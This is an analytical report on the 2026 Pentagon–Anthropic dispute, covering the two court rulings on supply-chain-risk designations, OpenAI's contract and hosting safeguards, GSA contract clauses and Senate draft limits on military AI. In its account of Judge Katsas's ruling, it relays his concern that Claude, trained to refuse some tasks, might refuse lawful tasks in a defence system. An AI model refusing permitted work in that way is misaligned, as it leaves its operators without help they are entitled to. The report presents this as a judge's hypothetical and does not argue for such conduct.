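One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The military's targeting system, Palantir's Maven, reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision. His answer is what one would expect if Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Without seeing them, the company also could not tell the public whether its model had contributed to the deaths, or check whether the Pentagon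 had kept to the contract.

### Moving to other suppliers

The Pentagon could run Claude without Anthropic's help, but it could not quickly stop using it. In March, staff and contractors told Military Times they were reluctant to give Claude up. Some delayed, and others prepared to return to it after the dispute. One official said staff had begun searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, which Claude used to do for them. Developers lost Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which the Pentagon had used widely.

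Maven was a particular problem because it contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. Any replacement model also needed certification for military networks. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

By Michael's account, the move went faster than that. In May the Pentagon expanded its classified AI work with eight other companies. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, and that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). He expected to finish by the end of the month, about four weeks after the deadline set by the 180-day order of 5 March. A Pentagon spokesperson later told MeriTalk that the department had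 stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

It is hard to judge how much the military lost by switching from Claude to other models. In March one contractor called Claude the best model available and complained that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. He had an obvious interest in calling the switch a success, but the rival models had also improved by then. He told Vincent and other reporters that, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model because any supplier might fall behind.

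## Two courts on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon could have ended its agreement with Anthropic and bought from another developer without calling Anthropic a security risk. Hegseth instead used two laws meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of government systems, which can also restrict what the Pentagon's contractors use. On 3 March 2026 he signed one supply-chain-risk designation under Section 3252 and another under the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic challenged both six days later. It won the Section 3252 case in August but lost the FASCSA case in September, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

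### Why there were two cases

FASCSA requires suppliers to file challenges directly in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's post about contractors in Judge Lin's trial court in California. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* points out that the D.C. Circuit was therefore not hearing an appeal from Lin. Appeals from her rulings go to the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states.

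The two laws define a supply-chain risk in similar language, but they differ on who has to pose the risk and what that person might do.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
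| What they would do it to | A national security system | Information-technology products covered by the Act |
| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" how the system works | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works |
| Result for Anthropic | Lin struck down the designation on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, 2-1, on 25 September 2026 |

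Both lists begin with sabotage and malice, so a judge who reads "otherwise manipulate" alongside those terms would take it to mean something like tampering. On its own, the phrase could cover any deliberate change to how a product behaves, including a safety limit that the supplier openly announces.

### Judge Lin's injunction of 26 March

Lin first issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case. She found that Anthropic would probably prove unconstitutional retaliation, a denial of due process and violations of administrative law. She wrote that nothing in Section 3252 supported the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential adversary on these grounds, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026).

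Her order restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, before Trump and Hegseth posted their announcements. It neither required the Pentagon to use Claude nor stopped it from moving to other suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit but never asked for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### The August ruling on retaliation

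On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect, but argued that a position in a contract negotiation is not protected speech. Judge Lin disagreed, because the Supreme Court has recognised that contract talks can raise matters of great public concern, and Anthropic had argued publicly about how the government should use AI.

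Lin inferred the motive largely from what officials had written. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. Michael cited the company's hostility in the press in his memorandum as one reason its risk level had risen. Trump and Hegseth had accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Because the private talks had been polite and Anthropic had offered to help with a handover, Lin took this accusation to mean that the two men resented the public pressure.

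The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without saying so publicly. Lin answered that the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years, and that nobody there had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute reached the newspapers. The government's lawyers had also said that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Lin reasoned that, if so, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing the Pentagon's terms. This argument is less conclusive than the evidence from the memorandum, because an official might reasonably trust a supplier more after it had agreed to the terms.

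The government also asked for the more lenient test that courts use when the state acts as an employer or customer. Lin held that the test did not apply, because the government had done far more than end a contract, and that Anthropic would win under it anyway. At the July hearing, she asked whether the government could lawfully end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

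### Due process

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a legal right. Lin found that the designation had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for government work. The company estimated that, if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

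Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after suing. Lin thought a warning would have mattered, because Michael's memorandum rested on a mistake about Anthropic's access to deployed models, and the company could easily have corrected it. She accepted that the government may act first in an emergency, as when it freezes a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. But the government had not shown such urgency here, since the Pentagon controlled when it would install any new Claude model and so had time to ask Anthropic first.

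Lin relied heavily on a decision the D.C. Circuit itself had made nine days earlier. In that case, the government had labelled a firm called Hesai a "Chinese military company", and the judges held that it should first have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let the company reply.

### Why Section 3252 did not fit

Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic's contract terms gave it an "operational veto" and that this met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. Lin read the definition as covering covert acts and hacks. In its own 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on particular terms. If it did, the law would hardly limit the defence secretary.

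The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law and its own regulations require:

- Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure would work, and explain to Congress which ones he had considered. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none discussed any alternative.
- The risk assessment had to come from the under secretary for intelligence. It came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time.

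The government called these errors harmless. Lin refused to assume that Hegseth would have made the same choice with better information, or that Congress would have done nothing if he had briefed it properly.

Lin also found the decision arbitrary, meaning that the government had not given a reasoned and genuine explanation for it. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and the Pentagon's main justification changed during the lawsuit. Meanwhile, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and April news reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Lin found it hard to believe that the same government thought the company might sabotage its software.

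### The ban on contractors' other dealings, and the relief

Under Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, a firm that made army boots could not have used Claude to answer its customers' emails. The government conceded that no statute authorised this. Its lawyers asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant it, but she pointed out that he had never withdrawn the order and that the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by denying contracts to firms that disobeyed. More than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about the government's measures, and law firms had told contractors to reconsider their ties to Anthropic.

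Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order, and granted a permanent injunction against the government's measures. She also ruled that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully when they cut off Anthropic on Trump's instructions. The government wanted her to send the designation back to the Pentagon for correction while leaving it in force. She refused, partly because the government had obeyed her temporary order for five months without identifying any harm.

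Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose its AI suppliers and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. The ruling therefore let Anthropic keep its two limits without punishment, but did not require the Pentagon to keep buying a model subject to them.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the Pentagon's uncertainty. In his view, a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier of critical technology should not keep control over lawful military uses. Most of this objection is about whom the Pentagon should buy from, a choice Lin had left to the Pentagon. It is relevant to the designation only if the uncertainty also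 justified treating Anthropic as an adversary.

### The D.C. Circuit refuses a stay

In the FASCSA case, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while the court considered Anthropic's challenge. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during a war. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, and agreed to hear the case quickly.

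The panel did not decide whether the designation was lawful. But its order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), identified Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms as the "impetus" for the determination. Lin had already found that the company's public criticism was likely a substantial cause.

The judges' differences became clear at the hearing on 19 May. Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Henderson told Anthropic's lawyer that she saw no evidence of malice. She called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular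 overreach'*.

### Training as manipulation

On 25 September Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the FASCSA designation. Anthropic had argued that "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit the whole definition to people with bad motives, but Katsas held that "manipulate" carries no such limit. He found that Anthropic met the definition because it deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which changes how the product works. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as writing that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He said he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) adds that he considered manipulation in this sense a "certainty", since Anthropic openly builds in its restrictions.

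Katsas then explained why this manipulation could endanger national security. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him describing Anthropic as "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". In a missile defence system, for example, Claude might refuse to help during an attack because Anthropic had trained it to refuse in some other situation. The operators would be in the same danger whatever Anthropic's reasons for that training.

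Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. This reasoning did not require Anthropic to have any access to a deployed model. The majority also cited earlier refusals of government requests and the disagreement over Claude's use in an overseas operation.

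Those episodes are weak evidence that Claude would fail in a weapon system. The refusals that the government stressed in California came from the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and the two disputed limits existed only in the contract. But the majority asked whether Hegseth could reasonably see a risk that Anthropic might train such limits into a later model. Showing that takes much less proof than showing that the company had done so or planned to.

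Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's ruling, because Section 3252 refers to an "adversary" and FASCSA does not. This difference is the best argument for his reading. Congress wrote the FASCSA definition several years after the one in Section 3252 and replaced the two words that most clearly suggest hostility, "adversary" and "subvert". Judges usually assume that such changes are deliberate.

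Yet if "manipulate" covers every deliberate change to a product, the law hardly needed to mention sabotage or malice. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements described a different kind of threat.

### Free speech and due process in Washington

The majority agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but disagreed about what caused the exclusion. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas noted that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon still signed an agreement with it in 2025. Officials kept negotiating even after Amodei published his January essay on AI weapons, and acted only when the company finally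 refused the contract term. Katsas thought the court could learn little from Hegseth's insults, and that even his post was mainly about access to Claude.

The events of February fit both accounts. Hegseth made his threat before Amodei's public refusal and told Anthropic that it could avoid the designation by accepting the clause, which supports Katsas. But the complaint about the press in Michael's memorandum supports Lin, because Michael wrote it as an official assessment, without the bluster of a social media post. The courts were also judging different measures. Lin considered a permanent government-wide ban and an order against private firms' unrelated business. A failed negotiation explains these less easily than it explains the Pentagon's decision to keep Claude out of its own work.

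On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had let the company contest the decision. Hegseth had also found an "urgent national security interest" that required immediate action, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March and the determination on 19 March. It later asked the Pentagon to reconsider and received an answer by early June. The company could object only after the exclusion had taken effect. Lin had found that inadequate under Section 3252, but the majority thought an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

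### Henderson's dissent

Henderson concluded that FASCSA did not authorise the designation, so she did not need to decide the free speech claim. In her view, Congress passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product is not such a threat. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor who wants to keep a lawful limit must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

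Her objection is mainly about bargaining power. In an ordinary negotiation, a supplier that refuses a customer's terms loses that sale. If the customer can declare the supplier a security risk, a supplier that refuses may also lose many other customers. A small firm that earns most of its income from defence contractors would find it very hard to refuse.

### How far the majority's reasoning reaches

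Other AI developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so by Katsas's definition they all manipulate their products, including those that have accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic differed because it disagreed with the Pentagon over which uses the contract should allow, which made the Pentagon doubt Anthropic's future models.

The reasoning could also apply to ordinary software. Most large suppliers can send customers updates, which can remove functions as easily as add them. Many programs stop working when a customer's licence expires. Suppose a company sells the air force a maintenance program that locks after a missed payment. The company has deliberately designed the program to deny its use, and under the majority's reading its purely commercial motive would be irrelevant. The same would be true of a safety limit that stops an engine from overheating.

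Even if Anthropic met the definition, Hegseth could exclude it only if he also found that removing Claude was necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Few billing disputes would justify such findings. But the official who makes them may be the same one whose demand the supplier refused, and the majority deferred to Hegseth's judgement when it reviewed his. These requirements may therefore restrain a cautious defence secretary more than one who wants to make an example of a supplier.

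The Pentagon had a practical reason to want more than the right to stop buying Claude. It had received the model through Amazon and Palantir, so ending its own agreement with Anthropic might have left Claude in products that other companies supplied. Government lawyers made this argument in California, but Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum and that ordinary purchasing rules already seemed to offer ways to deal with risky subcontractors. A clause in each contract forbidding the use of Claude might have solved the problem without labelling Anthropic a danger.

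### What contractors have to do

Although Lin struck down the other designation, the FASCSA exclusion still bars contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to look for both direct and indirect uses, and to check carefully what they are certifying when a customer asks whether they use Claude. Indirect use may be hard to find. A contractor might buy an office program that sends requests to Claude in the background, or hire a subcontractor whose programmers use Claude Code.

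The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Anthropic from working for the rest of the federal government, and Lin's permanent injunction still protects other companies' dealings with Anthropic that are unrelated to Pentagon work. An aircraft maker may use Claude to design an airliner but not a fighter for the Pentagon. A large company can perhaps keep those projects apart, but a small one may find it easier to stop using Claude. Anthropic could then lose business that the Pentagon has no legal power to forbid. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors who rely on Claude risk breaching their contracts and disrupting their operations unless Anthropic gets the decision overturned.

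### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider, or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reported. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed FASCSA's requirements for notice and a response, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier due process decisions, and that the majority ignored evidence of retaliation. Lin's use of the Hesai decision suggests that the due process argument is serious, although Hesai's case did not involve FASCSA.

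Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with a reading of FASCSA that could cover so many suppliers, though the government can reasonably say that no other American AI company has yet faced such a designation.

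Two days later, in the Lawfare article *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), Samuel Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The court had not announced a decision by then, and the exclusion remained in force.

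## Terms other developers accepted and the rules for federal AI buying

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI accepted an all-lawful-uses clause, which Anthropic had refused, but announced limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that sounded much like Anthropic's. Anthropic had strict contract terms but no technical means of enforcing them. OpenAI's terms rely more on existing law, but the company says it runs the safeguards around its models itself.

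### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the main clauses, which let the Pentagon use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI says it will not support using them for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

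The contract defines these limits mostly by referring to existing rules. It bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause cites the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare did not depend on Pentagon policy.

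The first version of the surveillance clause had the same weakness. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with the Fourth Amendment and several surveillance laws. The government could arguably still have bought personal data legally and used a model to combine it, the practice that worried Amodei. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

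The Pentagon thus seems to have accepted a limit stricter than the law, which allows it to buy such data. Michael finished his memorandum against Anthropic the same day, and it listed the company's insistence on terms stricter than the law among its reasons. The new clause explicitly mentions purchased data, which makes it difficult to argue that the clause adds nothing to existing law, though a government lawyer could try by citing its opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws." The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave the government more room, because analysts who study a foreign network may pick up Americans' messages without meaning to.

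OpenAI also says that the contract holds the Pentagon to today's surveillance and weapons rules even if the government later loosens them. The clauses it published give an edition date only for Directive 3000.09. Elsewhere they name a statute or refer to "applicable" directives, which the Pentagon might read as whatever version is in force at the time.

### Control through hosting

OpenAI relies on how it delivers its models at least as much as on the contract's wording. The models run only in the cloud, never on "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI runs the safeguards around the models, which it calls the safety stack, and can update the classifiers in them. Company engineers with security clearances work alongside government staff. OpenAI says these arrangements let it check independently whether the Pentagon is keeping to the limits.

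If this description is accurate, OpenAI has a power that Anthropic lacked with Claude Gov. A classifier that can block requests would let OpenAI stop a particular use as it happens. In principle, a company that can update such a classifier could also set it to block everything, effectively switching the model off. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of wanting that kind of control over operations, then signed a contract with OpenAI, which may have it.

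OpenAI has not published the details that determine how firmly it holds this power. In its statement, it does not name the cloud or explain who operates the computers. The operator could presumably cut off OpenAI's access. OpenAI also claims "full discretion" over its safeguards, but the clauses it quotes do not mention that discretion.

If a classifier stopped officers from using OpenAI's model to plan a lawful strike, the Pentagon could accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise to allow all lawful purposes. OpenAI could reply that the contract also requires the Pentagon to follow established safety protocols. During the dispute, the officers would still be unable to use the model for the strike. A developer that hosts its own model can therefore keep an off-switch that it seems to have given up in the contract, though it might be in breach if it used the switch for anything beyond the agreed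 limits.

This arrangement also benefits the Pentagon. If a classifier blocks a legitimate request by mistake, OpenAI can fix the classifier without training a new model. A refusal trained into the model itself would be as slow to remove as one in Claude Gov.

OpenAI argues that cloud-only delivery rules out fully autonomous weapons because such weapons need a model on the device. This is convincing for a drone that has to keep working after it loses contact with its base, but less so for a fixed missile battery with a reliable connection, which could use a model running in a distant data centre. To prevent that use, OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers and the contract's narrower wording.

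OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms, though it doesn't expect to need to. It would first have to discover the breach. Its engineers and classifiers give it a better chance of doing so than Anthropic had, but secrecy rules might prevent it from explaining publicly why it was leaving. It would also have Anthropic's exclusion in mind. OpenAI told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation, but any supplier can see how officials responded when Anthropic disagreed with them about permitted uses.

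| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's published terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted uses | Those within Anthropic's usage policy | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
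| Where the model runs | Closed government networks | Cloud only |
| Safeguards during use | A monitor that cannot block requests | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Developer's response to a breach | Contract remedies only | Ending the contract, and perhaps blocking the use |

OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. Amodei called the deal "safety theater" in the staff memo that leaked on 4 March. After the changes of 2 March, OpenAI's surveillance clause is about as strong on paper as anything Anthropic asked for, and OpenAI is better placed to enforce it. Its contract is clearly weaker on weapons, because the Pentagon writes much of the policy that sets the limit.

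### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms, but did not announce that the Pentagon had agreed. Hegseth's January memorandum ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in all its contracts for AI services. Google, Elon Musk's xAI and any other company that has signed since then have therefore presumably had to accept at least that language.

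A supplier's real control then depends on what else it kept. OpenAI says that some other developers reduced or removed their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. It doesn't name them, and it has an interest in making its rivals look careless. A developer that accepts all lawful uses, removes its safeguards and delivers the model to a closed network has almost no control left except the freedom to withhold the next version. Even that gives it less leverage now that the Pentagon has several suppliers and can turn to another company.

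### Federal rules on biased answers

Federal buying rules also give agencies a say in how models behave. In 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. On 11 December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, turned the order into purchasing instructions, Memorandum M-26-04. The memorandum applies two principles to large language models. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should not slant its answers towards an ideological position. OMB told agencies to update their procedures by 11 March 2026 and to give users a way to report answers that break these principles.

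The Pentagon issued its own contract templates in October 2026. MeriTalk reported that a contractor has 15 business days to respond to written notice of an apparent violation. The templates make compliance a material term of the contract, which gives the Pentagon legal grounds to act if the contractor doesn't make a required correction. Contracting officers may adjust the wording to suit the risk and complexity of a purchase. They can also ask how a developer trained and evaluated a model, how it moderates content, and what other controls affect the model's answers.

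This procedure is a slow way to influence a model's behaviour, and it does not switch the model off. The contractor must respond within 15 days but need not have fixed the problem by then. A full correction could take much longer if the cause lies in the model's training.

A hostile official might try to use the neutrality principle against a developer's safety limits. Michael has already accused Anthropic of "policy bias", and the January memorandum attacked ideological "tuning". A developer could answer that declining a task is different from slanting an answer, and that refusing a task because the model is unreliable is not ideological. The requests for documentation are easier to defend because information about training and safeguards would help the Pentagon understand the models, though a dishonest supplier could still leave things out.

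### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, nearly extended the Pentagon's demand to civilian agencies. Its draft clause of March 2026 would have given the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, the draft would also have overridden suppliers' safety policies. A developer that accepted the clause could not have withdrawn permission later, even if it learned that an agency was using the model in a way the developer considered dangerous.

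Industry objected to the breadth of the draft, which also banned AI components from foreign companies. The next version, in June, pulled back from the lawful-purpose licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). That version also required the government to give contractors written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause. GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October.

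The final clause gives agencies an explicit off-switch for their own use of a model: "The Government retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time", as quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The June draft had let agencies suspend use only until the supplier resolved a performance problem. During a suspension, the developer can continue serving everyone else. The supplier must also provide "commercially reasonable means" for human oversight and intervention, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

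The clause overrides a supplier's terms of service when the two conflict, as the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The March draft included a licence for any lawful purpose, which would have overridden a developer's ban on mass surveillance. The June version dropped that licence, so such a ban is much more likely to remain in force.

Several other provisions make it easier for an agency to stop using a product or to notice that it has changed:

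- Contractors have to report changes to a model, and disclose any modification they know was made for a foreign government.
- They must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning about it.
- If the government ends a contract for cause, it can charge the contractor for the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order.

The company that signs the contract often doesn't control the model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that contractors remain responsible for meeting the requirements even when another company supplies the underlying model. In its discussion of the March draft, Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have had to vouch for its AI supplier, although it had bought access under a standard online agreement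 that it could not negotiate. Such a firm cannot make a large developer change its terms, but it can choose a developer whose terms already suit the government. If enough small firms do so, the government's preferences will influence developers that have never signed a federal contract.

GSA has reduced the number of firms in this position. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the final clause applies only if the government is buying a system in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The clause generally exempts a contractor's internal use, so it is unlikely to affect a firm that uses Claude for its own accounts. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, however, covers contractors' internal work on defence projects.

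GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", an exception to its normal purchasing rules that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes the clause a permanent regulation through formal rulemaking with public comment. The clause applies to new GSA solicitations from 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.

### How much the government's money matters

The Pentagon's direct spending on Anthropic was small compared with the other harm the government could do to the company. Their July 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, an average of at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court in California that the government's measures, if they took full effect, could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone. Even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the most the agreement could pay in an average year, and a company with that much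 revenue to lose can do without the Pentagon's own purchases.

Anthropic made its estimate while seeking an injunction, and assumed that the government would enforce everything, including Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, which Lin later struck down. The remaining designation costs the company less, but it still applies to contractors' defence work and may discourage them from using Claude elsewhere. Exclusion therefore probably costs a large developer more in lost business with contractors than in lost sales to the Pentagon. A start-up that sells mainly to the military could fail from the lost sales alone.

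The government's spending could matter more if it buys its own computers. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reported that the administration's fiscal 2027 budget request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. That is 230 times the ceiling of Anthropic's agreement. With enough computers, the government could host more models without relying on a commercial cloud company that could cut it off. It would still need developers to supply the weights and later versions, unless it used openly published models or trained its own.

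Congress may not provide the money. The $46 billion is part of a $350 billion package that the administration wanted to pass through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. The House's budget resolution allowed its armed services committee only $60 billion for such a package, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and the Senate has not adopted a budget resolution.

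### Congress's draft limits on military AI

An all-lawful-uses clause allows any use that is legal, so Congress can narrow every such contract at once by changing the law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do this in its draft of the defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets military policy and authorises spending. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) traced the proposal to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

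The text, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would give the military an off-switch for AI weapons. Operators would have to keep a way to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves illegally or in ways they did not intend. Commanders or operators should be able to intervene in an attack or end it at every stage of a mission. If an enemy jams or deceives an autonomous weapon, a fail-safe should let people take manual control. The draft also bans using AI for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and bans autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment".

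Several of these duties have qualifications. The Pentagon must provide for intervention and manual control only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A designer could therefore build a weapon too fast for anyone to interrupt and argue that its speed makes interruption inappropriate. The bill's policy statement tells the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy as far as practicable. It also says that nothing in the section should prevent the rapid deployment of AI in a war or national security crisis, when commanders would be most tempted to remove a human from the process.

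The draft waives most of these requirements for weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks, so long as an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment rather than people. The exemption would cover both examples Michael says he put to Anthropic, the drone swarm and the hypersonic missile. Amodei and the committee apparently agreed that missile defence needs to be treated differently from weapons that seek out human targets.

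The Pentagon would largely check its own compliance. Before it could develop or deploy a covered system, the under secretary for research and engineering, or someone the defence secretary chooses, would have to verify that commanders can exercise enough judgement over the system. Michael, who holds that post, also led the negotiations with AI suppliers. The Pentagon's operational test office would oversee the testing, but the Arms Control Association notes that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The bill would, however, create a central record of malfunctions and near misses, modelled on airlines' reporting systems.

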